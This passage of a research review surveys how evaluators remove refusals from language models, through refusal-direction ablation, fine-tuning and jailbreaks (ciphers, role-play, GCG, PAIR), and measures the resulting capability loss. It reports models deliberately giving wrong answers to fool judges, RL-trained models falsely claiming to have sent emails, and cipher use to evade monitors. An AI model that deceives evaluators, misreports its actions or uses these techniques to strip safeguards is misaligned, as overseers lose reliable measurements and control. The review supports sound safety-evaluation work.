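Removing directions had less uniform effects. After Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities, or addressed to them as if they were human. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that the models had originally refused, ablating the safety direction overturned between 1.8% and 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets overturned 69.5% to 87.1%. These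 results suggest that the directions share a large component that is poorly estimated from a narrow set of prompts. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones.

An evaluator should preserve refusals that stem from a model's inability to do a task, because the model may otherwise make up an answer.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the original experiment and found that removing a single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while the model continued to answer all the harmless ones. This supports the single-direction account as a first approximation, but the model would still refuse a fifth of an evaluator's harmful questions.

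Results vary widely among larger and newer models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited five pairs of older and newer open models and tested them on 972 harmful prompts. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could shift the model's first-word probabilities on harmless prompts. After plain ablation with a difference of averages, the models still refused between 21% and 90% of the harmful prompts. The worst case, Gemma-4-31B, refused no less often than it did before the edit. The best of the other methods cut that model's refusals to under 1%, so its high refusal rate after plain ablation was due to the editing method.

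Newer models were not always harder to edit. After editing, the newer release in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one, averaged over the methods that remove directions. Most of these results come from single runs, and repeat runs on the smallest pair varied by about 9 points. Young's search was also limited, so the figures don't show the lowest refusal rates anyone could achieve. For Qwen3.8-27B, the most successful edit in the study left 14.0% of prompts refused, while a version that someone else had already published refused 1.4%.

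Refusals may survive an edit for reasons other than the model having several refusal directions. According to Young, later layers may compensate for the edit, the model's architecture may reintroduce part of the direction, or the prompts may give a poor estimate of r. Even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, removing one may be enough. For an evaluator, knowing why refusals remain matters less than knowing how many remain, and the evaluator has to count them by running the edited model on the actual test. Phrase searches become less reliable after an edit. Their agreement with a language-model judge, corrected for chance, was 0.73 in the unedited models and 0.40 in the main set of edited models, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

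### What ablation breaks

If the refusal direction represented only refusal, removing it would leave a model's other abilities unchanged. Arditi and colleagues found that removing it lowered scores on most general tests by less than one percentage point on average. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

TruthfulQA was the only test on which every model did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions cover common misconceptions, including conspiracy theories, so some resemble the questions models learn to refuse. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the ablated version gave reasons for a cover-up. This is a change in behaviour more than a loss of knowledge, but it would lower scores on any test that rewards challenging a false premise.

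Later results range from no damage to a lot. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that ablation changed the MMLU scores of six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, by at most 2.1 points. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports a small loss on open-ended tasks, where an ablated Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 and the original scored 0.87.

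*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four ablation tools, three of them on general ability tests. Depending on the tool and the model, the GSM8K score rose by 1.5 points or fell by as much as 18.8, which was over a quarter of that model's original score. The tools share the same basic equation but differ in which layers they edit, how strongly they edit them, and whether they correct for side effects. For example, r usually includes part of what harmless prompts have in common, so removing r also removes something the model uses for ordinary requests.

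It is hard to predict which abilities ablation will damage. Young found arithmetic the most sensitive, but *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant change on GSM8K at any strength of ablation, while TruthfulQA scores fell by up to 21.8%. On the same study's two tests of specialist military knowledge, one score hardly changed and the other fell by 16.2%, at a strength that still left 49% of calibration prompts refused. A good result on MMLU or GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that ablation has preserved a model's knowledge of biology or its ability to program.

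### The three routes on the same models

These studies used different models and tests, so they can't show which route does the least harm. Kabir and Tiganj applied all three routes to the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same small set of harmful requests for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a separate collection for ablation.

On two common sets of harmful instructions, a judge scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). All three routes came close to 5 on both models. By this measure they worked equally well, but general tests of ability separated them sharply:

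| Model | Version | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 45.5 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen | Supervised | 37.6 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement | 47.4 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen | Ablation | 45.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama | Original | 51.8 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
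| Llama | Supervised | 32.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama | Reinforcement | 48.6 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| Llama | Ablation | 52.2 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 |

Llama's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 51.8 to 32.5 after supervised fine-tuning and to 48.6 after reinforcement learning, and rose slightly to 52.2 after ablation. Kabir and Tiganj scored this test by comparing the likelihood of each answer option, so refusals could not affect it. The fall to 32.5, which is not far above the roughly 25 expected from guessing, is therefore damage to the model. The zero for programming is harder to interpret, because a model that can still program scores zero if its answers are not in a format the test can run. Either way, an evaluator who gave this version of Llama hacking challenges would probably record almost no successes, and might conclude that the original model was harmless.

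Supervised fine-tuning does not always do this much damage. Lermen and colleagues saw no loss of performance on a much larger model, and the Llama-3 8B that Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned showed only small increases in error on general web text and on its own earlier replies. Both teams used LoRA, whereas Kabir and Tiganj trained all the weights. Kabir and Tiganj also used a step size a hundred times larger for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. They explain that stopping the supervised training earlier left the models less compliant, while continuing it did more damage, and they acknowledge that these settings may account for some of the difference between the two methods. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. Their results show that supervised fine-tuning can wreck a model even when its compliance score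 looks perfect, but they don't show that this usually happens.

Kabir and Tiganj also measured how many harmful answers were usable. They pooled two further sets of requests, counted how often each model complied, and checked which of the compliant answers were valid:

| Model | Version | Compliance | Validity given compliance | Valid answers as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 0.236 | 0.840 | 0.198 |
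| Qwen | Supervised | 0.673 | 0.802 | 0.540 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.562 |
| Qwen | Ablation | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.538 |
| Llama | Original | 0.233 | 0.933 | 0.218 |
| Llama | Supervised | 0.460 | 0.671 | 0.309 |
| Llama | Reinforcement | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.664 |
| Llama | Ablation | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.600 |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. All of the altered models came close to full compliance on the first two sets of requests, but none does here. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model which complies with everything on AdvBench will attempt every question on a biology test.

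Validity fell in every case, but the original models complied with less than a quarter of the requests, so their validity on those is weak evidence of how they would have done on the rest. Comparing the altered versions with one another partly avoids this problem, since they all started from the same model. On Llama, the version trained with reinforcement learning gave valid answers to 66% of requests, and the version trained with supervised fine-tuning to 31%. About two thirds of that gap comes from the fine-tuned version's lower compliance and one third from its lower validity.

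### How the altered models behave

The three routes also change the model's internals differently. Kabir and Tiganj took the refusal direction from the original models and put it back into the altered ones. This restored many refusals in the ablated models and some in the models trained with reinforcement learning, but it had almost no effect on the models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning seems to leave much of the refusal direction in place and change how the model uses it, while supervised fine-tuning changes the model more widely. Kabir and Tiganj caution that these measurements are mainly descriptive.

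Part of the refusal mechanism can remain after the weights are changed, so a test whose instructions mention safety could bring back refusals that the evaluator thought were gone. When asked directly, the models trained with reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as violations of safety policy, about as firmly as the original models did. When Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider safety before answering, the harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for the Qwen version and from 5.0 to 2.7 for the Llama version. They say that supervised fine-tuning made models insensitive to this instruction. The Qwen result supports this, with a fall from 4.8 to 4.1, but Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, at least as much as after reinforcement learning.

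Reinforcement learning also produced the false claims already mentioned. Asked to send an email, for example, a model without email access replied with the finished text as if it had sent it. To measure the tendency to invent facts, Kabir and Tiganj asked about things that do not exist and counted how often each model played along:

| Model | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
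| Qwen | 61% | 97% | 99% | 76% |
| Llama | 16% | 98% | 97% | 13% |

Kabir and Tiganj present this as a distinctive side effect of reinforcement learning, but the rates after supervised fine-tuning are just as high. They note that the supervised models often gave confused answers, while the models trained with reinforcement learning were otherwise capable, which makes their fabrications harder to spot. Ablation made Qwen somewhat less reliable but left Llama about as reliable as before. The Llama result fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that removing the safety direction leaves many other kinds of refusal intact.

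The likely cause is that the judge rewarded replies for complying and never for admitting a limit, such as that a thing does not exist. A short further round of reinforcement learning that did reward such admissions cut the rate from 97% to 2% for Llama and from 99% to 79% for Qwen. Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly for Llama, from 0.81 to 0.76, and for Qwen was 0.74 both before and after, to two decimal places. The validity of the harmful answers did not improve.

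### Reporting the route and its damage

Two versions of a model can comply with harmful requests at similar rates but differ in measured capability. The supervised and ablated versions of Qwen complied with 67% and 69% of the pooled harmful requests, and both gave valid answers to 54%. But the supervised version scored 25 on following instructions while the ablated one scored 70, and their programming scores differed by more than 13 points. These differences would matter most in agent tasks, where the model has to issue commands in an exact format over many steps and one malformed command can end the attempt.

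A score from an altered model is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how the model was altered and what the alteration damaged. The harmless questions used to estimate the damage should match the dangerous ones in subject and format. For a test of hacking skill, they should be ordinary programming and command-line tasks. The evaluator should also report how often the model complies on the dangerous test itself, under the same system prompt and instructions, because it may comply much more often on a public set of harmful requests.

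It also makes sense to try more than one method and use the best result on each test. This is safest when the training material teaches the model nothing about the test's subject, because a higher score is then more likely to reflect what the original model could already do. Kabir and Tiganj found that reinforcement learning on one category of harmful request removed refusals in most others too, with an average harmfulness score of about 4.6 out of 5. So an evaluator could in principle remove refusals on biology without training on biology.

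## Prompt-only elicitation and its cost in answer quality

Evaluators have to get past refusals through the prompt alone if they have no access to a model's weights, or if they have the weights but want to know what a paying customer could get. A prompt-only attack, or jailbreak, doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model as fine-tuning can. It can still make the answer worse, because the model has to process the attack along with the question and often has to follow the attack's instructions on how to reply.

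### Families of attack

Reframing keeps the request but changes the reason or setting given for it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks, sorts persuasive reframing into six groups, including appeals to authority, emotion and urgency. Role-play gives the model a character who would comply. People usually write these attacks by hand, and *JailMeter* (2026) classes the ones that circulate online as "manual" jailbreaks.

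Encoding attacks disguise the request by putting it into a cipher or another language, or by scattering pieces of it through harmless material. The attacker may also tell the model to disguise its reply. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

In automated search, a program looks for a prompt that gets the model to comply. GCG uses gradients to choose a string of tokens. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful prompts, and tries to keep them readable. PAIR and TAP use a second language model, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target model's replies. Many attacks combine several of these families.

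*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 explanation of why jailbreaks work. Some jailbreaks, such as role-play, create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. Others, such as ciphers, put the request in a form that the model can read but that its refusal training didn't cover.

### How an attack spoils the answer

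A model that doesn't refuse can still give the attacker a useless answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) distinguishes between replies unrelated to the request, replies too incoherent to use, and replies that are on topic but wrong or unworkable.

Why answer quality falls depends on the attack. A model that misreads part of a cipher answers a different question from the one asked. A rewritten prompt may lose a detail that the answer depends on, and a model playing a character may act the part without giving any information. Replying in cipher can also interfere with reasoning. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason while writing in it.

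The model may also spoil the answer deliberately. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that judges accept such answers and that more capable models are better at producing them. The researchers could reliably detect the dishonesty from the model's activations, but someone who can only send prompts can't see the activations.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give some idea of how common bad answers are. Their automatic checker splits a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and tests whether the steps come in a workable order. The checker was run on multi-step replies labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets. It rejected 51% of the sample from one dataset, 35% from another, 22% from a third and none from the fourth.

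These figures are rough. The samples had 49 to 77 replies, and a rejection only means that the checker disagreed with the original label. The checker also wrongly passed 42% of a separate set of replies that models had chosen to make dishonest, although this fell to 18% with a different judge model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the checker lets through some instructions that are too vague to follow.

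A wrong answer doesn't show that the jailbreak caused the error, since the model might have given the same answer without the jailbreak if it hadn't refused. To isolate the jailbreak's effect, an evaluator has to know how well the model does without it.

### The jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

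If a model gets 80% of questions right when it answers willingly and 60% right under a jailbreak, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the source of the scoring rubric described earlier, reported the effect in 2024, before it had this name. Earlier work had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When the StrongREJECT researchers tried this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

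*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* tested the effect of 37 jailbreaks on ability alone, using questions that the model would answer anyway. One experiment sent jailbroken harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. The other gave GPT-4o harmless MMLU exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both, the jailbreaks that made ordinary models most compliant tended to produce the lowest scores. The paper's first version reports that some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's MMLU score from 78% to 35%, a relative drop of 55%, even after excluding replies that didn't pick a valid option.

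In neither experiment did the jailbreak have to overcome a refusal. The Dolphin scores also came from the StrongREJECT rubric, which can miss errors.

### Teaching models to refuse easy questions

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in accuracy on questions that the model actually refused. Dangerous questions are poorly suited to this measurement because their answers are hard to grade and outsiders rarely have a version of the model that answers them willingly. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse questions with known answers, and used each model's accuracy before this change as the baseline.

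Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt telling the model not to answer questions on a subject. The second was to fine-tune the model on thousands of examples of declining such questions, after which two Llama models refused about 95% of school maths problems. The third relied on refusals that a model already had. They reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of them. To check that the odd wording wasn't what made the problems difficult, they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model solved.

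The five benchmarks used biology questions from WMDP, school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems, and the reworded problems. One of the eight attacks changed the model's weights by fine-tuning it to answer again. The other seven were a contrary instruction in the system prompt, many-shot prompting, translation, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP.

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%, on maths. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. When a system prompt told it to refuse them, the PAIR jailbreak got it to answer but reduced its accuracy by 91% from that level, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. Many of the wrong answers still looked competent. In one example, a model under a many-shot attack worked through a problem in detail but misapplied some pay rises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

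The contrary system prompt had no effect on accuracy, and many-shot prompting and fine-tuning largely preserved it. The model therefore still had the knowledge after learning to refuse, and the accuracy losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves. Models that had learned to refuse questions on one subject also did about as well as before on unrelated subjects.

The good result for fine-tuning may overstate how well the method works. Nikolić and colleagues retrained the model on proper questions and answers in the subject it had been refusing, which could have taught it more about that subject and so hidden any damage from the fine-tuning. The refusals were also recent and artificial, and may have been easier to reverse than those a developer builds in.

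An attack that rarely works isn't useful, even if its jailbreak tax is low. Against Llama 70B with a system prompt, many-shot prompting got answers to fewer than 20% of the WMDP questions. Nikolić and colleagues calculate accuracy under a jailbreak only over the questions the model answers, so the tax compares validity given compliance, v, with the baseline and leaves out the compliance rate, c. If the questions a model answers are easier than the rest, this calculation will understate the tax. Across the attacks, how often an attack worked was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy.

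PAIR's poor result is surprising, because *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* had ranked it among the most effective attacks. The difference may come from how answers were graded. A request for general instructions can still get a specific, convincing reply if the rewriting changes it slightly, but a maths problem that changes gets the wrong number. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to alter only the text around the question.

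Most attacks reduced accuracy about as much for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for those with 8 and 70 billion. Harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses. PAIR reduced Llama 70B's accuracy by over 80% on the hardest competition problems, and by even more on school arithmetic.

### The tax on stronger models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the measurement on five of the company's Claude models, from Haiku 4.5, the least capable, to Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 a second time with maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason at length before it answers.

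Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, either for a reward or on behalf of the British and American AI safety institutes. The rest came from published research. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, planted instructions and optimised strings.

The five multiple-choice benchmarks were proxies for dangerous biology capabilities. They were the WMDP biology questions; the part of the Virology Capabilities Test that needs no images; ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, which are sets of laboratory questions; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each jailbreak and for the baseline, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to decode the question first, and kept the best score.

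The table gives the percentage of baseline accuracy lost, averaged over the jailbreaks and calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published:

| Model | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | Virology | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 39 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 18.6 |
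| Opus 4.5 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 6 | 7.7 |

The average loss falls at every step, from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. These are averages over many attacks, some of which caused much smaller losses. The strongest attack known to Zhu and colleagues caused almost no loss.

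For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, nearly two thirds of the 7.7% average loss comes from CloningScenarios, and without that test the loss would be 3.5%. The test's questions describe long laboratory procedures, and the median jailbreak adds nearly 16,000 tokens to them, so they may be harder to decode. All the baseline scores on it are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. If so, a single question moves the score by three percentage points.

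Better decoding explains much of the improvement. In transcripts of three models on GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Among both ciphers and other attacks, the jailbreaks that added the most text also tended to lower performance the most. Attacks based on role-play and planted instructions typically lowered Haiku 4.5's performance considerably and the stronger models' performance by less than 10%.

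The tax was higher on questions that require reasoning than on those that mostly require recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a test needs by comparing scores with and without it. Reasoning raised the baseline score by about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. The average tax across all models was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that handling the jailbreak competes with the reasoning and that small errors then build up across steps, but they didn't test this.

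The pattern is tentative because it rests on only five tests. For Opus 4.6 without extra thinking, the rank correlation between how much reasoning a test requires and its tax is 0.9. For the same model at maximum thinking, the correlation calculated from the published accuracies is only 0.6, because the model's loss on GPQA Diamond fell to 6%.

A preliminary experiment suggests that the tax may be much larger in agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 thirty open-ended biology tasks, which it did with tools and help from other agents. The average loss across nine jailbreaks was 40%, ranging from 2% to 76%. For the cipher attacks, they instructed the agent to work in cipher throughout, because anyone monitoring it could otherwise read what it was doing. The agent complied in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The 40% therefore doesn't represent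 what a skilled attacker would lose. Such an attacker might preserve more of the model's ability, but might also lose more of it by making the agent use the cipher more consistently.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger Llama models, while Zhu and colleagues found a large benefit from stronger Claude models. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

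The most obvious difference between the two studies is the attacks they used. The heaviest losses in the 2025 study came from PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used no such attacks. If the rewrite drops part of the question, a stronger target model can't recover it. A cipher leaves the question intact for any model able to decode it, and stronger models decode better. So greater capability is likely to help with a set of attacks made up mostly of ciphers, but it may not help when most of the losses come from rewriting.

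How much rewriting a prompt lowers answer quality may depend on the model. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in quality from any attack was 26%, compared with 91% on Llama 70B. But the two models were tested on different questions and had learned to refuse in different ways, so this is weak evidence that Claude handles rewritten prompts better.

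The two studies also tested models of different ability. On WMDP biology, the only test both studies used, the three Llama models scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% without a jailbreak, and the Claude models scored from 82.2% to 89.9%. By this measure, the largest Llama was about level with the weakest Claude. The jailbreak tax could stay high up to roughly that level and fall beyond it, in which case both studies would be right.

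WMDP scores are a poor guide to where such a fall would begin, though. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 differ by only three percentage points on WMDP without a jailbreak, but the tax on that test is 33% for Haiku 4.5 and 14% for Sonnet 4. The Llama models belong to one generation and differ mainly in size, whereas the Claude models also differ in age and training. Raising thinking effort also cut the average tax for Opus 4.6 from 11.4% to 7.7%, with no change in the weights.

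Keeping the best of ten prompting strategies probably made the benefit of capability look larger. The strategy that most often won was decoding the question first for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, and just asking for the answer for Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't make use of the more elaborate instructions. Nikolić and colleagues didn't run a comparable search over prompts, so their tests were less likely to reveal how much a stronger model could recover. Taking the best of ten is more realistic for estimating what a determined attacker could get.

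The two studies also used different baselines. In the 2025 study, the model had learned to refuse the questions, and the jailbreak had to overcome those refusals. In the 2026 study, the questions were harmless and the baseline was the same model answering them normally. Zhu and colleagues also counted every question, so their accuracy corresponds to c·v, while Nikolić and colleagues measured v alone. A weak model that can't decode a question may give no answer, so counting every question could also make weak models look worse in the 2026 study.

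The multiple-choice format has the opposite effect, because it can hide some of the loss in answer quality. A model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would still score about 25% by guessing, a loss of only 69% of its baseline, whereas it could lose nearly all of its accuracy on arithmetic problems. In Zhu and colleagues' published example, the jailbreak also encodes only the question and leaves the answer options in ordinary text, so a model that failed to decode the question could still choose the most plausible option. A request for written instructions provides no options to choose from, so the loss in answer quality on such requests could be larger than these tests show.

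These differences explain why the headline figures are so far apart, though the figures aren't comparable because 92% is a maximum and 33.1% is an average. The differences don't show whether larger Llama models would have done better against ciphers, or whether Claude would keep its advantage against a set of attacks based on rewriting. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other developers' models, but they tested only Claude.

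### Using the tax in a capability test

Zhu and colleagues measured how much each of 28 jailbreaks harms the answer separately from whether it gets past safeguards. Most of the 28 don't defeat Anthropic's current filters, so the average loss of 7.7% is little evidence of what an attacker would lose with attacks that work, which could be higher or lower.

Attacks that get past filters can make a model's answers much worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply to evade Anthropic's filters. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond without the attacks, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, which are relative drops of 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between the two drops as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

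Much of this loss in answer quality comes from hiding the exchange from a filter. An evaluator who can turn the filters off only has to overcome the model's own refusals. A simpler attack may be enough, and it may reduce the model's ability less.

Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic, whose models they tested. They withhold the full jailbreaks to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. Their conclusion is inconvenient for Anthropic, however, because they advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse when arguing that a model is safe to release.

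An evaluator also can't scale up a jailbroken model's score using a published figure for the loss in answer quality, because that loss varies so much with the attack, the model and the task. As with changes to the weights, the evaluator has to measure the loss on matching harmless questions, which should also need as much reasoning as the dangerous ones. Even this will miss a model that recognises dangerous questions and deliberately answers them wrongly, because the model has no reason to do that on harmless ones.

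## Weight-level and prompt-only attacks on the same models

Changing the weights can damage a model, and a jailbreak can make its answers worse, so it isn't obvious which will give an evaluator the higher score. Finding out requires testing both on the same model with the same questions, as Che and colleagues did on 65 models. Their results are the main support for the claim that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can achieve, meaning one that errs on the high side. If fine-tuning gets more out of a model than any prompt does, an evaluator who relies on it won't understate the risk from prompts.

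### Models with unlearned biology

The main experiment tested unlearning rather than refusals. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They saved eight versions of the model from each method, at even intervals during training, and added one version released by other researchers.

The methods differ in how they suppress the knowledge. Representation rerouting (RR) trains the model so that text about hazardous biology produces activations unrelated to the original ones. ELM trains it to imitate a model that lacks this knowledge. TAR trains it to withstand fine-tuning by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training.

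Che and colleagues attacked every version in 11 ways and measured its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Five were prompt attacks: GCG, AutoPrompt (also guided by gradients), BEAST (guided by the model's own probability estimates), PAIR, and a short introduction written by a person. The other six tampered with the model:

- two added a learned disturbance to its activations, one where tokens first become numbers and one at a later layer
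- one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least
- one fine-tuned it with LoRA on ordinary encyclopedia text
- two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and one by training all the weights.

### Why the attacks had to be universal

Every attack had to be universal, meaning that it had to use the same added text or the same altered model for all the questions. Without this rule, an attack could raise the score of a model that knew no biology. An attacker who knew that the answer to one question was B could search for a string that made the model say B, and could get a perfect score by repeating this with a new string for each question.

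A universal attack uses the same string for every question, so the string can't simply push the model towards the correct letter, which changes from question to question. A model that was always pushed towards B would score about 25%, the same as guessing. The attack can raise the score much above that only if the model uses some knowledge of the subject. Che and colleagues took a similar precaution with BEAST. They placed its text between the question and the answer options so that the search could not take the options into account.

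The rule also weakens the prompt attacks. A real misuser can tailor a prompt to each request and rephrase it when it fails. PAIR normally works this way, but Che and colleagues had to adapt it to write one ending for all the questions. Fine-tuning loses little under the rule because the altered weights apply to every question anyway, so the comparison favors fine-tuning.

### What the attacks recovered

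To choose a version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

General ability is a weighted average of three tests. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. With representation rerouting, WMDP accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability fell by about 0.01, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96.

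The table gives WMDP accuracy for the original model and for the best-scoring version from six of the eight methods:

| Model | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
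| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who tried only prompts on the RR model would have measured 0.28 and concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. Tampering raised the score to 0.66, close to its original level. Only the TAR model resisted tampering, but it had lost most of its usefulness. Its score on a test of conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues say that it often struggled to write fluently.

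Across all 65 models, the researchers compared the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the models. They then tried a prompt attack belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Only team members affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

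Fine-tuning was also cheap. A forward pass runs text through the model, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Che and colleagues counted how many of each they needed to develop an attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Disturbing the activations | 600 | 600 |
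| Deleting weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

GCG takes a lot of compute because it tests many candidate token swaps, and the counts imply 512 forward passes for every gradient. However, passes vary in the work they require because the amount of text in each one varies. The count for fine-tuning also looks too low, since the paper's main text gives a limit of 16 training steps but its list of settings includes runs of up to 50. Even 50 steps would be far fewer than the thousands of passes that GCG needs.

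Fine-tuning on biology papers probably worked mostly by recovering what the models already knew, rather than by teaching them new biology. A single training step on papers without hazardous content raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and one step on such papers could hardly have taught the models that many answers.

### How far the 64 of 65 can be trusted

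The 65 models provide far fewer than 65 independent tests, because they all descend from one model and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that other models may behave differently.

The prompt attacks' success rates were also strongly correlated across the 65 models, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one attack usually resisted the others. Beating all five is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because a different kind of prompt might do better. The institute's attack was the only real check on this, and it beat fine-tuning on five models. The team also tried many-shot prompting and translation, but left them out because they consistently failed.

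The results may not carry over to other tests. Che and colleagues had scores for the same models on a separate biology test from the institute. After they controlled for each model's WMDP score, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP was a poor predictor of the score on the other test. They conclude that tampering can reveal something about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

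An attack that usually outperforms the best prompt doesn't necessarily predict well how prompts will do. The most reliable predictors were milder attacks, such as deleting weights and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, from r = 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks. An evaluator might therefore use fine-tuning on the hazardous subject as a cautious estimate, and the milder attacks to judge which of several models is more exposed to prompts.

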